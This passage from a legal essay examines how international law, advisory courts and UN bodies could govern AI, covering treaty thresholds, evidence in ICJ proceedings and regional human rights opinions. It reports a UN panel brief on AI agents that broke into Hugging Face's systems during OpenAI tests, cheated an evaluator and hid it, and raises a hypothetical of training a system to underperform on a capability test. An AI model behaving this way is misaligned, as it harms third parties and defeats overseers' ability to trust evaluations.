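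A government could not rely on these gaps to do as it likes with military AI, because the limits of one treaty's scope do not limit the rest of international law. The convention has no rule on national defence that could conflict with a general duty. Its national security clause expressly assumes that other law continues to apply, and another article preserves human rights and related obligations under the parties' other agreements.

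The convention could still help a court interpret a general duty. It requires parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights. A court might decide that a diligent government would make this assessment, at least if that government has joined the convention.

The EU AI Act is regional legislation, so its effect on international obligations is more limited. It bans certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of international law. Likewise, France and Germany cannot reduce their obligations to Brazil by adopting a law with other EU members. The Act's safety requirements may be evidence of what a careful regulator can achieve, but one region's rules do not create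 a worldwide custom.

Governments have also discussed a protocol on autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Article 2 provides that neither the convention nor its protocols reduce the parties' other obligations under humanitarian law. If a new protocol allowed some autonomous weapons under certain conditions, a state that met those conditions would still have to distinguish civilians from combatants. But the protocol's rules on human control might help a court decide which precautions an attacker should have taken. If governments negotiated a separate treaty instead, they would need to write a similar clause or leave the issue to the courts.

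### A dangerous system just below the threshold

A hypothetical treaty prohibits any AI system that scores above 80 out of 100 on an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. A company in State A, which has joined the treaty, asks for a licence to release a system that scores 78. The government's evaluators warn that, with widely available software tools, the system could disable a neighbouring country's power grid. State A grants the licence without conditions because the score is below 80.

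Supp

ose the customary duty to prevent significant harm covers this kind of damage, which is open to argument, and the treaty contains nothing about its relationship to other law. The treaty and the duty do not conflict, because State A can comply with both by refusing the licence or attaching conditions to it.

State A would then have to show that the parties intended the treaty to exclude the duty. It might prove that some governments wanted a threshold of 60 and accepted 80 only in exchange for inspections. That history would not be enough under the Court's 2025 reasoning, so the general duty would still apply.

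A score of 78 would not necessarily be prohibited under the duty. The threshold would still affect how much care judges expected, because the parties had considered the danger and thought a ban unnecessary below 80. If the evaluators had found nothing alarming, State A's compliance with the treaty would be good evidence of diligence. But their warning meant that State A knew of a specific and serious risk that the score did not capture. It would probably have to restrict access, warn its neighbour or require the company to fix the problem, and refuse the licence if nothing else would work.

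If State A knew that the company had trained the system to underperform on the test, it would struggle to claim good-faith compliance even with the treaty. The type of threshold also matters. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Such a limit is easier to check than a capability score but measures danger less directly, so staying below it would be weaker evidence that a state had been careful.

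The parties could change the result by adding a clause. The wording below is illustrative.

| Clause in the treaty | Probable effect on State A |
|---|---|
| "Nothing in this treaty affects other obligations under international law." | The general duty applies, and State A has almost no *lex specialis* argument. |
| "Parties may license systems that score 80 or below." | The result is uncertain. State A can claim a right to license the system, but a court may hold that it must still take reasonable care when using that right. |
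| "The compliance committee shall be the only means of addressing harm caused by AI systems." | The general duty may survive, but an injured party may be unable to claim compensation in court. |
| "As between the parties, this treaty alone governs the prevention of harm from AI systems, including those that score 80 or below." | The treaty displaces the general duty between the parties. |

Even the last clause would have limits. State A would still owe the neighbouring country the customary duty if that country had not joined the treaty, because two states cannot remove a third state's rights by treaty. And if State A's own forces used the system to attack the grid, the clause on preventing harm would not excuse a violation of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

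States with large AI industries might demand such a clause before accepting any red line. Other governments would then have to weigh a clear ban above 80 against the protection they would lose below it. The trade could be worthwhile if the test captured most of the danger and the parties could lower the threshold quickly, but not if developers could easily keep dangerous systems at 78.

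## How courts establish facts about a technology in advisory proceedings

In the example of the system that scored 78, the evaluators' warning largely determined how much care State A owed its neighbour. Judges asked about a real AI system would need a similar warning, but nobody has to give them one in advisory proceedings.

### What reaches the judges

The UN Secretariat supplies the first material, a dossier of documents likely to help the Court with the question, and can add to it later. For the climate request, the UN's lawyers sent one set of documents in mid-2023 and another that October.

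States and international organisations then file written statements, comment on each other's statements and speak at hearings. The International Court of Justice received written statements from 28 states on the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons, and 91 written statements on climate change. It admits international organisations that it thinks can probably provide useful information. On that basis, it admitted both the WHO and OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, to the climate proceedings.

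An AI company cannot submit material itself and would need a government or an international organisation to present it. Non-governmental organisations may send in statements, but the International Court of Justice keeps these out of the case file and treats them as ordinary publications, which states can cite.

In a lawsuit, a state that asserts a fact generally has to prove it, and the other side can attack the proof. When Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, each side's lawyers cross-examined the other's scientists. Advisory proceedings have no opposing sides to test the evidence this way. The Court's Statute allows it to commission its own experts, but it rarely does. Judges mostly rely on questions to the participants instead. At the end of the climate hearings, four judges asked questions, and 67 participants replied in writing.

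Governments can also put witnesses in their delegations. At the nuclear hearings in 1995, the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke for Japan and Lijon Eknilang spoke for the Marshall Islands, all without being cross-examined. Eknilang came from Rongelap, an atoll contaminated by fallout from an American nuclear test in 1954.

### The missing facts about small nuclear weapons

In 1996, the judges established the general facts with little difficulty. They found that nuclear explosions release immense heat and energy, along with prolonged radiation, and that nobody can confine the destruction in space or time.

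The Court had more trouble with low-yield nuclear weapons, which are much less powerful than the bombs built to destroy cities. The United Kingdom argued that using one against warships at sea, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. If so, some uses might comply with humanitarian law. The Court replied that no state defending such uses had stated the precise circumstances that would justify them, or dealt with the danger that a limited attack would escalate into all-out nuclear war. It therefore had no "sufficient basis" for deciding whether the argument was valid.

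The Court had said it could answer without comparing types of nuclear weapons, but part of its answer depended on whether one type was different. Better evidence might not have helped much, because whether a small nuclear strike escalates depends on how leaders react when frightened, which no dossier could have settled.

A state that had to prove the same claim in a lawsuit would probably have lost on that point. In the advisory proceedings, the lack of evidence left the question open. That suited the nuclear powers well enough, and governments that benefit from an open question have little reason to supply the missing facts.

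### Why the climate evidence was easier

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had established most of the relevant facts before anyone asked a court about climate change. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on the IPCC's reports in 2024, and the International Court of Justice did so in 2025, noting that participants agreed the reports were the best available science.

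The IPCC has 195 member countries. Every five to seven years its experts review thousands of scientific papers and assess how far scientists agree. They present each finding either as a fact or with a stated level of confidence. Government representatives then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. By the time governments argued in The Hague about their obligations, they had already accepted the main facts at IPCC meetings, so disputing them in front of the judges would have been awkward.

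Some of those facts were politically sensitive. The Court cited an IPCC finding that developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent. The Court was reluctant to assign blame even though it had this data.

On 26 November 2024, six days before the hearings opened, the judges met past and present IPCC authors, at the Court's invitation, to better understand the panel's main findings. The opinion describes the meeting in a single sentence and does not record the questions or answers. The lack of a record did little harm because the science was published and the participants accepted it. Experts disagree much more about AI, so if the Court held a similar meeting about it, governments would reasonably want to know what the experts told the judges and have a chance to reply.

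### Buergenthal's objection and the majority's answer

In the 2004 proceedings on Israel's wall, Judge Thomas Buergenthal argued that the Court should have declined to answer because it lacked the necessary facts. IJL (2025), an association of Jewish lawyers, quotes his objection in a submission opposing the premises of a later request about Israel.

Buergenthal applied a test from the Court's 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, which requires the Court to have enough information to reach a judicial conclusion on any disputed fact it must settle to give its answer. He thought the Court had not examined the facts about Israel's right of self-defence, its security needs and the military necessity of the wall, given the repeated attacks on Israelis.

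The judges voted fourteen to one to give the opinion, and the majority thought the Court had enough information to do so. The UN Secretary-General had sent a long dossier on the wall's route and its effects on Palestinians, including reports by UN officials who had visited the area. Israel had limited its written statement to whether the Court should answer at all, but the statement also described its security concerns, and other Israeli government documents on the subject were public.

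Buergenthal rejected the suggestion that Israel should have supplied more information. Israel was not a party, so it had no duty to take part or to prove anything, and the Court could not hold its silence against it. His argument is strong on self-defence, because the majority said the material before it had not convinced it that the wall's route was necessary for Israel's security, which comes close to placing a burden of proof on a state that had none. The argument is weaker as a reason to refuse the whole request, since any government could then block an opinion by withholding its files.

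Under the Western Sahara test, the wording of a question affects how much evidence the judges need. If asked what a state must do before a company under its jurisdiction tests AI agents that can break into computers, they need general facts about such agents. They would need documents that only OpenAI and the American government are likely to have if the question were whether the United States supervised the company properly.

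### Scientific panels on AI

The nearest equivalent of the IPCC is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel's job is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. That role would suit judges, who need facts but have to work out the legal obligations themselves.

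The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September 2026. The brief is about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests at OpenAI. It draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR, and wider research. The panel found that no human had directed the agents' individual steps and that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. If the General Assembly asked the Court about AI agents, the Secretariat could include the brief in the dossier.

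Governments have not approved the brief, however, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). This helps the panel work quickly and independently, and the brief came out about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But a government could reject the findings before the Court without contradicting anything it had agreed to earlier. The United States might well do so. A day after the panel released the brief, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI, and he mocked people who say AI will kill everyone (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

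Government approval isn't strictly necessary, since the Court relied in 2004 on UN reports that Israel had not approved. But the judges would have to explain why they believed the AI panel, which they hardly had to do for the IPCC.

Another possible source is the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Governments nominate advisers to comment on the report but do not approve it line by line. The House of Lords Library cites its finding that some AI systems had begun to show rudimentary abilities to undermine human oversight. The judges could check the UN panel's findings against the report's. Agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it looks, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

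McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that many of the UN panel's questions, such as how countries should attract investment in AI, are political, and that its claim to independence needs more support. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel's brief treats a company's failure to secure its tests as a mysterious fault in the model. They also object to passages that attribute motives to the agents, such as one about agents willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group.

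The two sides are closer than this suggests. The panel itself said the immediate lesson of the incident was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and its brief said that words like "seek" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour. A court applying due diligence could avoid part of the argument, because a government can require secure tests whatever explains the agents' conduct. But the explanation would affect what else a government must require. If current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, as the panel fears, stronger barriers around the tests may not be enough.

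### Disputed forecasts and withheld evidence

Experts disagree most about the worst outcomes, with some considering human extinction plausible and others thinking it highly unlikely. In a passage quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the panel concluded that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". News reports can obscure this uncertainty. Borenstein, for example, described the brief as warning of a "slight but real potential" of catastrophic harm, although the panel had not estimated a probability.

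This is a problem for judges who have to weigh how probable the harm is, and they may not be able to rely on the precautionary approach outside environmental law. Their findings would be better supported if they started with events that have already happened. Recorded break-ins can justify a duty to contain AI agents during tests without a forecast about the survival of humanity.

Companies control much of the evidence even about past events, including the logs and the details of how they trained the models. METR's investigation provided a limited outside check on OpenAI's account. Before METR published its findings, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that OpenAI had engaged METR to briefly review specific questions, not to fully investigate the causes.

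In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice said it would treat material from a single source with caution and pay particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representative acknowledged unfavourable facts. By analogy, OpenAI's admission that its agents attacked another company is fairly credible, but its descriptions of its own safeguards would need more support.

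The Court cannot force a company to produce documents. A government may be able to do so under its own law and then share what it learns with the Court. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, although it requires officials to protect trade secrets. The United States and China could probably provide the most information, but they may have the strongest reasons to withhold it.

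Facts about military AI are even harder to establish, because the UN panel's remit covers only the non-military domain and armed forces rarely publish tests of their weapons. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the United Kingdom refused on grounds of naval secrecy to hand over orders to its warships, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. The United Kingdom was a party to that lawsuit, and a state that only submits a statement in advisory proceedings has even less to fear from withholding evidence. If such a state claimed that its autonomous weapons could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, the judges might again find that they had no sufficient basis to decide.

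### How far AI could advance before the answer

In July 2026, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters on the UN panel's warning that it is hard to produce the evidence governments need to regulate AI as fast as the technology changes. Advisory proceedings would make this worse because they take many months. The nuclear opinion came about 19 months after the General Assembly's request, although the Assembly had asked for it "urgently". The law of the sea tribunal took 17 months to give its climate opinion, and the International Court of Justice took 28.

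METR has a measure that gives a rough idea of how much AI might change in that time. It gives software and research tasks to AI models and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If time horizons double every four months, 28 months is seven doublings:

2^(28/4) = 2^7 = 128

If AI models could complete one-hour tasks when the Assembly requested an opinion, newer models would be able to complete 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks, by the time the Court answered.

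The four-month figure is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using METR's stricter measure of tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also gave a figure of roughly four months. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days for models released since 2024, but about seven months since 2019. The table shows that small differences in the doubling time have large effects over two years. It includes the Court's opinion on Israel's wall as an example of a fast proceeding.

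| Proceedings | Months from request to opinion | Growth if horizons double every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's wall, ICJ | 7 | 5 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Climate change, law of the sea tribunal | 17 | 56 times | 19 times | 5 times |
| Nuclear weapons, ICJ | 19 | 90 times | 27 times | 7 times |
| Climate change, ICJ | 28 | about 760 times | 128 times | 16 times |

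Past models offer a check on these numbers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the month of the climate request, and GPT-5 in August 2025, about two weeks after the opinion. METR estimated their time horizons at 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. It later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the true increase may have been closer to 50-fold. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the trend is continuing.

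If time horizons grew 128-fold, evidence that a model can't carry out a long cyberattack by itself could be badly out of date before the judges used it. That increase would not make AI 128 times as dangerous, though. METR's tasks provide little evidence about whether a model can persuade voters or help someone grow a virus, and a longer horizon does not show that a model will disobey instructions.

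The Court can move faster. It gave its opinion on the wall in seven months and answered the December 2024 request about humanitarian aid in ten. It can also accept new documents during the proceedings and ask participants for updates at the hearings. But the judges took seven months after the climate hearings ended to deliver their opinion, and time horizons that double every four months would more than triple in that period.

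Small states may not want the fastest possible schedule. The Court extended the deadlines in the climate proceedings three times, which gave participants almost seven extra months to comment on each other's statements. Vanuatu, the request's leading sponsor, was among the governments that asked for more time.

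## Advisory opinions of regional human rights courts

A single government can request an advisory opinion from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights without a majority in the General Assembly or a specially drafted treaty. Article 64 of the American Convention on Human Rights opens the procedure to every member of the Organization of American States (OAS), even those that never joined the Convention, such as the United States and Canada. OAS organs can also request opinions within their own fields.

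A question may concern the Convention or other treaties that protect human rights in the Americas. In its first opinion, in 1982, the court said it could interpret a human rights provision in any treaty that applies in American states, even if the treaty is mainly about something else and has members outside the region. A government can also ask whether its own laws comply with these treaties. In 1984 the court reviewed proposed changes to Costa Rica's constitution, so a state might send it an AI bill before parliament votes.

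Anyone may submit written observations to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights when it considers a request for an advisory opinion. Rodríguez Orúe (2023), in *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency*, calls these proceedings the most participative of any international tribunal, though he was working at the court as a legal assistant. According to the court, the climate request drew 263 briefs from 613 participants, one of them a company. An AI developer could therefore present its own evidence to this court, which it cannot do at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). But the procedure is no faster than the ICJ's, as the climate opinion took almost 30 months.

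### Anticipatory adjudication and its risks

Contesse calls human rights courts' use of advisory opinions to influence governments "ruling through advice." He describes a mechanism, anticipatory adjudication, in which a court also tries to guide national judges. This can save a lot of time, because victims must normally go through their national courts and then the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights before the Inter-American Court hears their complaint. A person wrongly flagged by a police camera system may never even learn that they have grounds for a complaint.

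Contesse's case study is OC-24/17 ("OC" abbreviates the Spanish for advisory opinion, and the last number is the year). Costa Rica asked about name changes for transgender people and the property rights of same-sex couples. The court answered that states should open marriage itself to same-sex couples. It published the opinion in January 2018, weeks before a presidential election in Costa Rica, and a candidate who campaigned against it won the first round but lost the run-off. Costa Rica has allowed same-sex marriage since 2020. Contesse acknowledges that the country implemented the opinion, but argues that the court misused its advisory powers and put the regional human rights system at risk.

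In April 2019 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay pushed back with a declaration to the Inter-American Commission that stressed state sovereignty and asked for a "margin of appreciation", or leeway in how each state applies a right. IGSD's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Doctrine of Conventionality Control* (2026), a memorandum from an environmental research institute, notes that some people saw this as a reaction to the court's reluctance to allow such leeway. But Argentina, Chile and Colombia still sent the court new requests for advisory opinions in January 2023, after elections had brought other leaders to power.

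A request about AI would run the same risk if the judges answered a much broader question than the state had asked. A state that wanted advice on police use of facial recognition might get an opinion on every use of biometric data, and its neighbours might object that the court had not heard their arguments.

### Duties to people across a border

Human rights treaties usually protect only people within a state's jurisdiction. Courts have generally taken this to mean people on its territory, in foreign territory it effectively controls, or under the control of its agents abroad. Under this reading, a family whose fishing grounds are ruined by a neighbouring country's oil spill is outside that country's jurisdiction.

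Colombia asked the court about this problem in 2016. ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment* suggests that Colombia was worried about its neighbours' projects, such as Nicaragua's planned canal between the Caribbean and the Pacific, and wanted legal certainty about its own offshore activities. The court concluded in OC-23/17 that if an activity on a state's territory causes damage that violates the rights of people abroad, those people are within that state's jurisdiction, because the state effectively controls the activity and is in a position to prevent the harm.

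Jurisdiction alone does not make the state responsible. Three further conditions apply:

1. The state knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to protected rights.
2. It failed to take the measures that anyone could reasonably have expected of it.
3. A causal link connects the significant environmental damage to the violation of rights.

The court also set minimum duties much like those in the later climate opinions of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the International Court of Justice, including regulation, impact assessment and precaution. States must also prepare contingency plans and limit any damage that occurs.

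The judges called jurisdiction over people abroad "exceptional" and said courts must examine it case by case. Maria Banda, who wrote the ASIL commentary and was counsel in the proceedings, adds that later cases must still clarify how direct the causal link must be. This matters because causation helps determine both whether the treaty applies and whether the state has broken it.

The European Court of Human Rights declined to take a similar step in 2024, when it ruled on a complaint over climate change that young people from Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. The court held that a state's control over emissions at home did not bring people abroad within its jurisdiction, partly because such a test would have almost no limits. That concern is fair for greenhouse gases, which affect everyone, but weaker for a mine that poisons one river or a cyberattack on one hospital.

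### The climate emergency

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), also known as OC-32/25, answered the climate request from Chile and Colombia by requiring "enhanced due diligence" from states. Some elements of this standard, such as thorough risk assessment and supervision of companies, resemble the ICJ's later account. Others come from human rights law, such as the duties to check that climate measures do not create new vulnerabilities and to give the public information and a say in decisions.

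The court was also more specific than the ICJ was about customary law. Each state must set a legally binding target for cutting emissions, with deadlines, and make it more ambitious over time. It must also pass laws requiring companies to exercise due diligence on human rights and climate throughout their value chains, which include suppliers and customers. Companies must disclose emissions across their value chains and take steps to reduce them. States must discourage greenwashing and undue corporate influence on climate rules.

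The court relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for its facts. It also gave states criteria for recognising the best available science, including whether the research is up to date, has gone through rigorous peer review, explains its uncertainties and lets others verify the results through published data and models. Much of the evidence about frontier AI would do badly on these criteria, because developers run many of the relevant evaluations themselves and rarely publish enough for an outsider to repeat them.

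The court's most disputed finding was that international law already prohibits, as a peremptory norm, causing massive and irreversible environmental damage. Unlike ordinary customary law, a peremptory norm binds even a state that has always objected to it. The court adopted this finding by four votes to three, with its president dissenting. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) calls it the opinion's "most legally audacious" contribution on the sources of law.

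The majority reasoned that people cannot enjoy any human right on an uninhabitable planet. Because peremptory norms already protect some of those rights, the majority considered it illogical not to categorically ban destroying the conditions those rights require. It also relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights in a way that achieves their purpose.

International lawyers normally use the International Law Commission's test, under which a norm is peremptory if a very large and representative majority of states accepts that no exception to it is possible. Markus Gehring, who defends the finding in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), concedes that the court did not follow this method and that several states had told the ICJ that climate rules did not have this status. He replies that an existential threat justifies a more dynamic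 approach, and cites support for some version of the idea from countries including Vanuatu, Panama, Ghana and Burkina Faso.

A few supporters from different regions fall far short of a very large majority. The court majority's reasoning would also apply to nuclear war, yet the ICJ could not decide in 1996 whether using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful. The ICJ did not identify a peremptory climate norm in its own climate opinion, published less than three weeks after OC-32/25.

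The Inter-American judges said that states had reached consensus on existential risks to the environment and had identified the conduct responsible. No comparable consensus exists on AI, though campaigners for AI red lines might still find the judges' reasoning attractive because it produces an absolute prohibition.

### Must national judges follow the opinions?

The Inter-American Court's doctrine of conventionality control could give its opinions more effect inside a country than those of the ICJ. The term is modelled on constitutional review, in which courts check laws against a constitution. In a 2006 case about a Chilean amnesty law that had shielded police officers accused of killing a teacher in 1973, the court held that national judges must check domestic laws against the American Convention and take account of the court's own interpretation of it. Later judgments extended this duty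 to every public authority.

In 2014 the court said in OC-21/14 that these authorities must also consider its advisory opinions. According to a book chapter that IGSD quotes, this does not make an opinion binding in the way a judgment binds the state that lost the case. But the practical difference may be small if judges must test national law against the court's interpretations, including those in its advisory opinions.

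The legal basis for conventionality control is weaker than this account suggests. The Convention obliges states to comply with judgments in their own cases, but not with advisory opinions. The court derived the wider duty from its reading of the Convention, much as the law of the sea tribunal wrote its own rule on advisory opinions. The International Law Commission has cited the doctrine as a possible exception to the general rule that international courts do not create binding precedent, but it also noted that several states in the Americas had doubts.

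National high courts disagree about the opinions as well. The positions below come from the chapter quoted by IGSD.

| Position on the court's advisory opinions | Countries |
|---|---|
| Binding or nearly binding | Argentina, Bolivia, Colombia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador |
| Not binding | Guatemala, Mexico, Peru, Venezuela |
| Unsettled | Brazil, Chile, Uruguay |

Most of the first row comes from a 2012 study, and IGSD warns that the courts of Argentina and Colombia have not held a fixed position. Mexico's Supreme Court gives the opinions considerable interpretative weight, and their standards can become binding there if a later judgment adopts them. Peru's Constitutional Court had leaned towards treating the opinions as binding, but a 2020 decision related to OC-24/17 showed that a majority no longer did. This partly supports Contesse's warning, since the opinion he criticised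 seems to have tested the limits of the Inter-American Court's authority in Peru.

The uncertainty about Brazil and Mexico is particularly inconvenient for a government seeking rules on AI, because they are the two largest countries in Latin America.

### Mexico's question about gun makers

In November 2022, Mexico asked the Inter-American Court what responsibility firearms makers have if their negligent business practices lead to violations of the right to life, and what states must do to give victims access to justice. Mexico relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as well as the American Convention, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports. Including the Covenant was useful because the United States has ratified it.

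The guns are comparable to AI in one respect, since a manufacturer in one country makes a legal product and somebody else uses it to hurt people in another. Mexico had also sued American gun manufacturers and shops in US courts. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled against Mexico in the case against the manufacturers, while a separate suit against five Arizona shops continued.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted advisory opinion OC-30/25, on illicit firearms trafficking, in December 2025 and issued it on 5 March 2026 (Neff, 2026, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Issues Opinion on Illicit Firearms Trafficking*). Under the opinion, states must exercise due diligence to prevent trafficking, including by marking and tracing weapons. They must also ensure that gun companies adopt compliance measures to avoid or reduce the risk of human rights violations. If a state or company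 fails in its duty of prevention, victims must have effective remedies, including across borders.

Just Security's *Firearms Trafficking Comes to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, written by a legal adviser to Mexico's foreign ministry, says the opinion largely supports Mexico's arguments. ICIJ's *Human rights court calls on governments to crack down on weapons trafficking* (2026) likewise reports that governments must monitor manufacturers more closely. Of the 64 submissions to the court, only those from the United States and an American gun industry association opposed Mexico's position.

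The association objected that Mexico was trying to influence pending American lawsuits, according to *Mexico Tries to Use International Courts to Attack American Gun Makers*, an article in the partisan Shooting News Weekly. The judges answered the request anyway. They have refused requests that might prejudge complaints within the Inter-American system, but these lawsuits were in the United States, which does not accept their jurisdiction.

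Judge Pérez Manrique wrote separately that the opinion did not sufficiently develop the responsibility of a state that fails to regulate its arms industry when the weapons cause harm abroad. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Inter‑American Court's Warning Shot* reports that he also wanted more on the liability of parent companies. Gun violence is harder to attribute to the exporting state's failure than cross-border pollution is, because a smuggler and a shooter come between the state and the victim. The same problem would arise if a criminal used an AI model to plan an attack.

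### The African and European courts

African Union members, the Union's organs and African organisations that the Union recognises can also ask the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights for advisory opinions. The court may interpret the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and other relevant human rights treaties, unless the African Commission is already examining the matter. The court's answer to the pending climate request may show how far it will go in defining duties for a global hazard. An earlier request on poverty failed because of the recognition requirement, which would probably also exclude most digital rights groups, though a sympathetic government could make a request on their behalf.

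The European Court of Human Rights has much less scope to answer questions before a dispute arises. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may request an opinion on the European Convention, but not on the content or scope of the rights the Convention protects.

Protocol 16 to the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 2018, lets the highest courts of participating states ask the European Court of Human Rights for advisory opinions on Convention rights. They may ask only in a case already before them. The opinion does not bind them, but it can prevent a later complaint to the Strasbourg court. France's highest civil and criminal court obtained the first such opinion in 2019, on how to recognise the mother of a child born to a surrogate abroad. If a challenge to a welfare algorithm reached that court, it could request an opinion too, but the French government could not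 request one before introducing the system.

### What a state could ask about AI

Del Campo (2025), in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, identifies privacy, free expression, equality and due process as the main Inter-American rights that new technologies affect. She finds that rules about specific uses tend to be clearer than rules about a technology as a whole. A request could follow the same approach. These questions are illustrations:

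- **Surveillance:** May police use facial recognition on everyone who crosses a public square, and who must authorise it?
- **Automated decisions:** What explanation and human review must a state provide if software recommends refusing someone a disability benefit?
- **Cross-border harm:** What must a state do about an AI system on its territory that endangers the lives of people in another country?

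The court would have the most existing law to draw on for the surveillance question. In a 2023 judgment about Colombian intelligence agencies that spied on a group of human rights lawyers, it recognised a right to control one's personal data. The judges may decline a question that their earlier decisions already answer, so a government would need to explain what AI adds, such as the ability to identify everyone in a crowd even when none of them is a suspect.

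The court already applies due process guarantees to administrative proceedings as well as trials. In its climate opinion, it also said that judges should correct unequal access to evidence, if necessary by reversing the burden of proof. If the court extended this approach to automated decisions, a benefits agency might have to show that its software had not discriminated against an applicant, because the applicant cannot inspect the software.

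The cross-border question is the hardest. OC-23/17 concerned environmental damage, and the court would have to extend its test to harm done through software. It would also have to decide which state controls the activity, since the developer, the data centre and the user may each be in a different country. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, its home state can regulate the release but cannot recall the copies. A system running in an identified data centre would be much closer to the factory or oil platform the judges had in mind.

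Even a clear answer from the Inter-American Court would not bind the governments of most frontier AI developers. China, Britain and France are outside the OAS. The United States is a member but has not ratified the American Convention and does not accept the court's jurisdiction over lawsuits. The court says that all OAS members should consider its interpretations, because the interpretations also draw on the OAS Charter and the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man. The US government has long maintained that the Declaration is not legally binding.

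An opinion from the Inter-American Court could still affect American companies when they sell to governments in Latin America. A judge in Costa Rica might stop a ministry from using a system that fails the Court's standards, whoever built it, but could not order the developer to stop training its next model in California.

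## General comments by UN human rights committees

Each UN human rights committee is a group of independent experts that monitors how states apply one human rights treaty. It can publish its interpretation of that treaty as a general comment, which some committees call a general recommendation. A committee can do this without waiting for a request, whereas a regional court needs one before it can give an advisory opinion. Several general comments and recommendations already deal with AI.

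### How a committee writes one

The Human Rights Committee has 18 members and monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It can issue general comments whenever it considers them appropriate, even if nobody has asked it a question or accused a state of anything. After the committee picks a subject, one member acts as rapporteur and prepares a draft. The members debate the draft, publish it for comment and then go through it again paragraph by paragraph.

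The UN Human Rights Committee began work on General Comment 36, about the right to life, in 2015. It adopted the text on 30 October 2018 to replace two comments from the 1980s, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018). The Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women completed the last stage of its work on an addendum about women in armed conflict, which covers AI, quickly. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Addendum to General Recommendation No. 30* (2025) gives 9 December 2025 as the deadline for comments, and the UN's information service in Geneva (UN Geneva, 2026) reported its adoption the following February.

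Anyone may comment on a draft. The Global Justice Center (2025), a human rights organisation in New York, commented on the addendum, and an AI company presumably could too. Some contributors to General Comment 36 did not reveal their names publicly. One Committee member, Mr Muhumuza, questioned whether anonymous contributors should be able to make far-reaching suggestions. The rapporteur, Yuval Shany, replied that some organisations needed confidentiality and that the members knew their identities.

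| | ICJ advisory opinion | General comment |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A UN organ or agency with the power to ask | The committee itself |
| Who may contribute | States and international organisations | Anyone |
| Who decides | Judges, who deliberate in private | Independent experts, who debate drafts largely in public |
| Which law it covers | Any international law relevant to the question | One treaty |
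| Effect | Not binding, but a statement of the law by the UN's principal court | Not binding, though courts may give it weight |

A committee can issue a general comment without a majority in the General Assembly, so a powerful government cannot stop one by pressuring smaller states. But a government that dislikes the comment can say that no state asked for it or voted for it.

### Autonomous weapons and the burden of proof

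In a paragraph on new weapons in *General comment No. 36* (2019), the UN Human Rights Committee said that states that develop, buy, sell or use weapons must always consider the effect on the right to life. It added that states should not develop autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" and put them into operation, in war or in peace, "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant international law.

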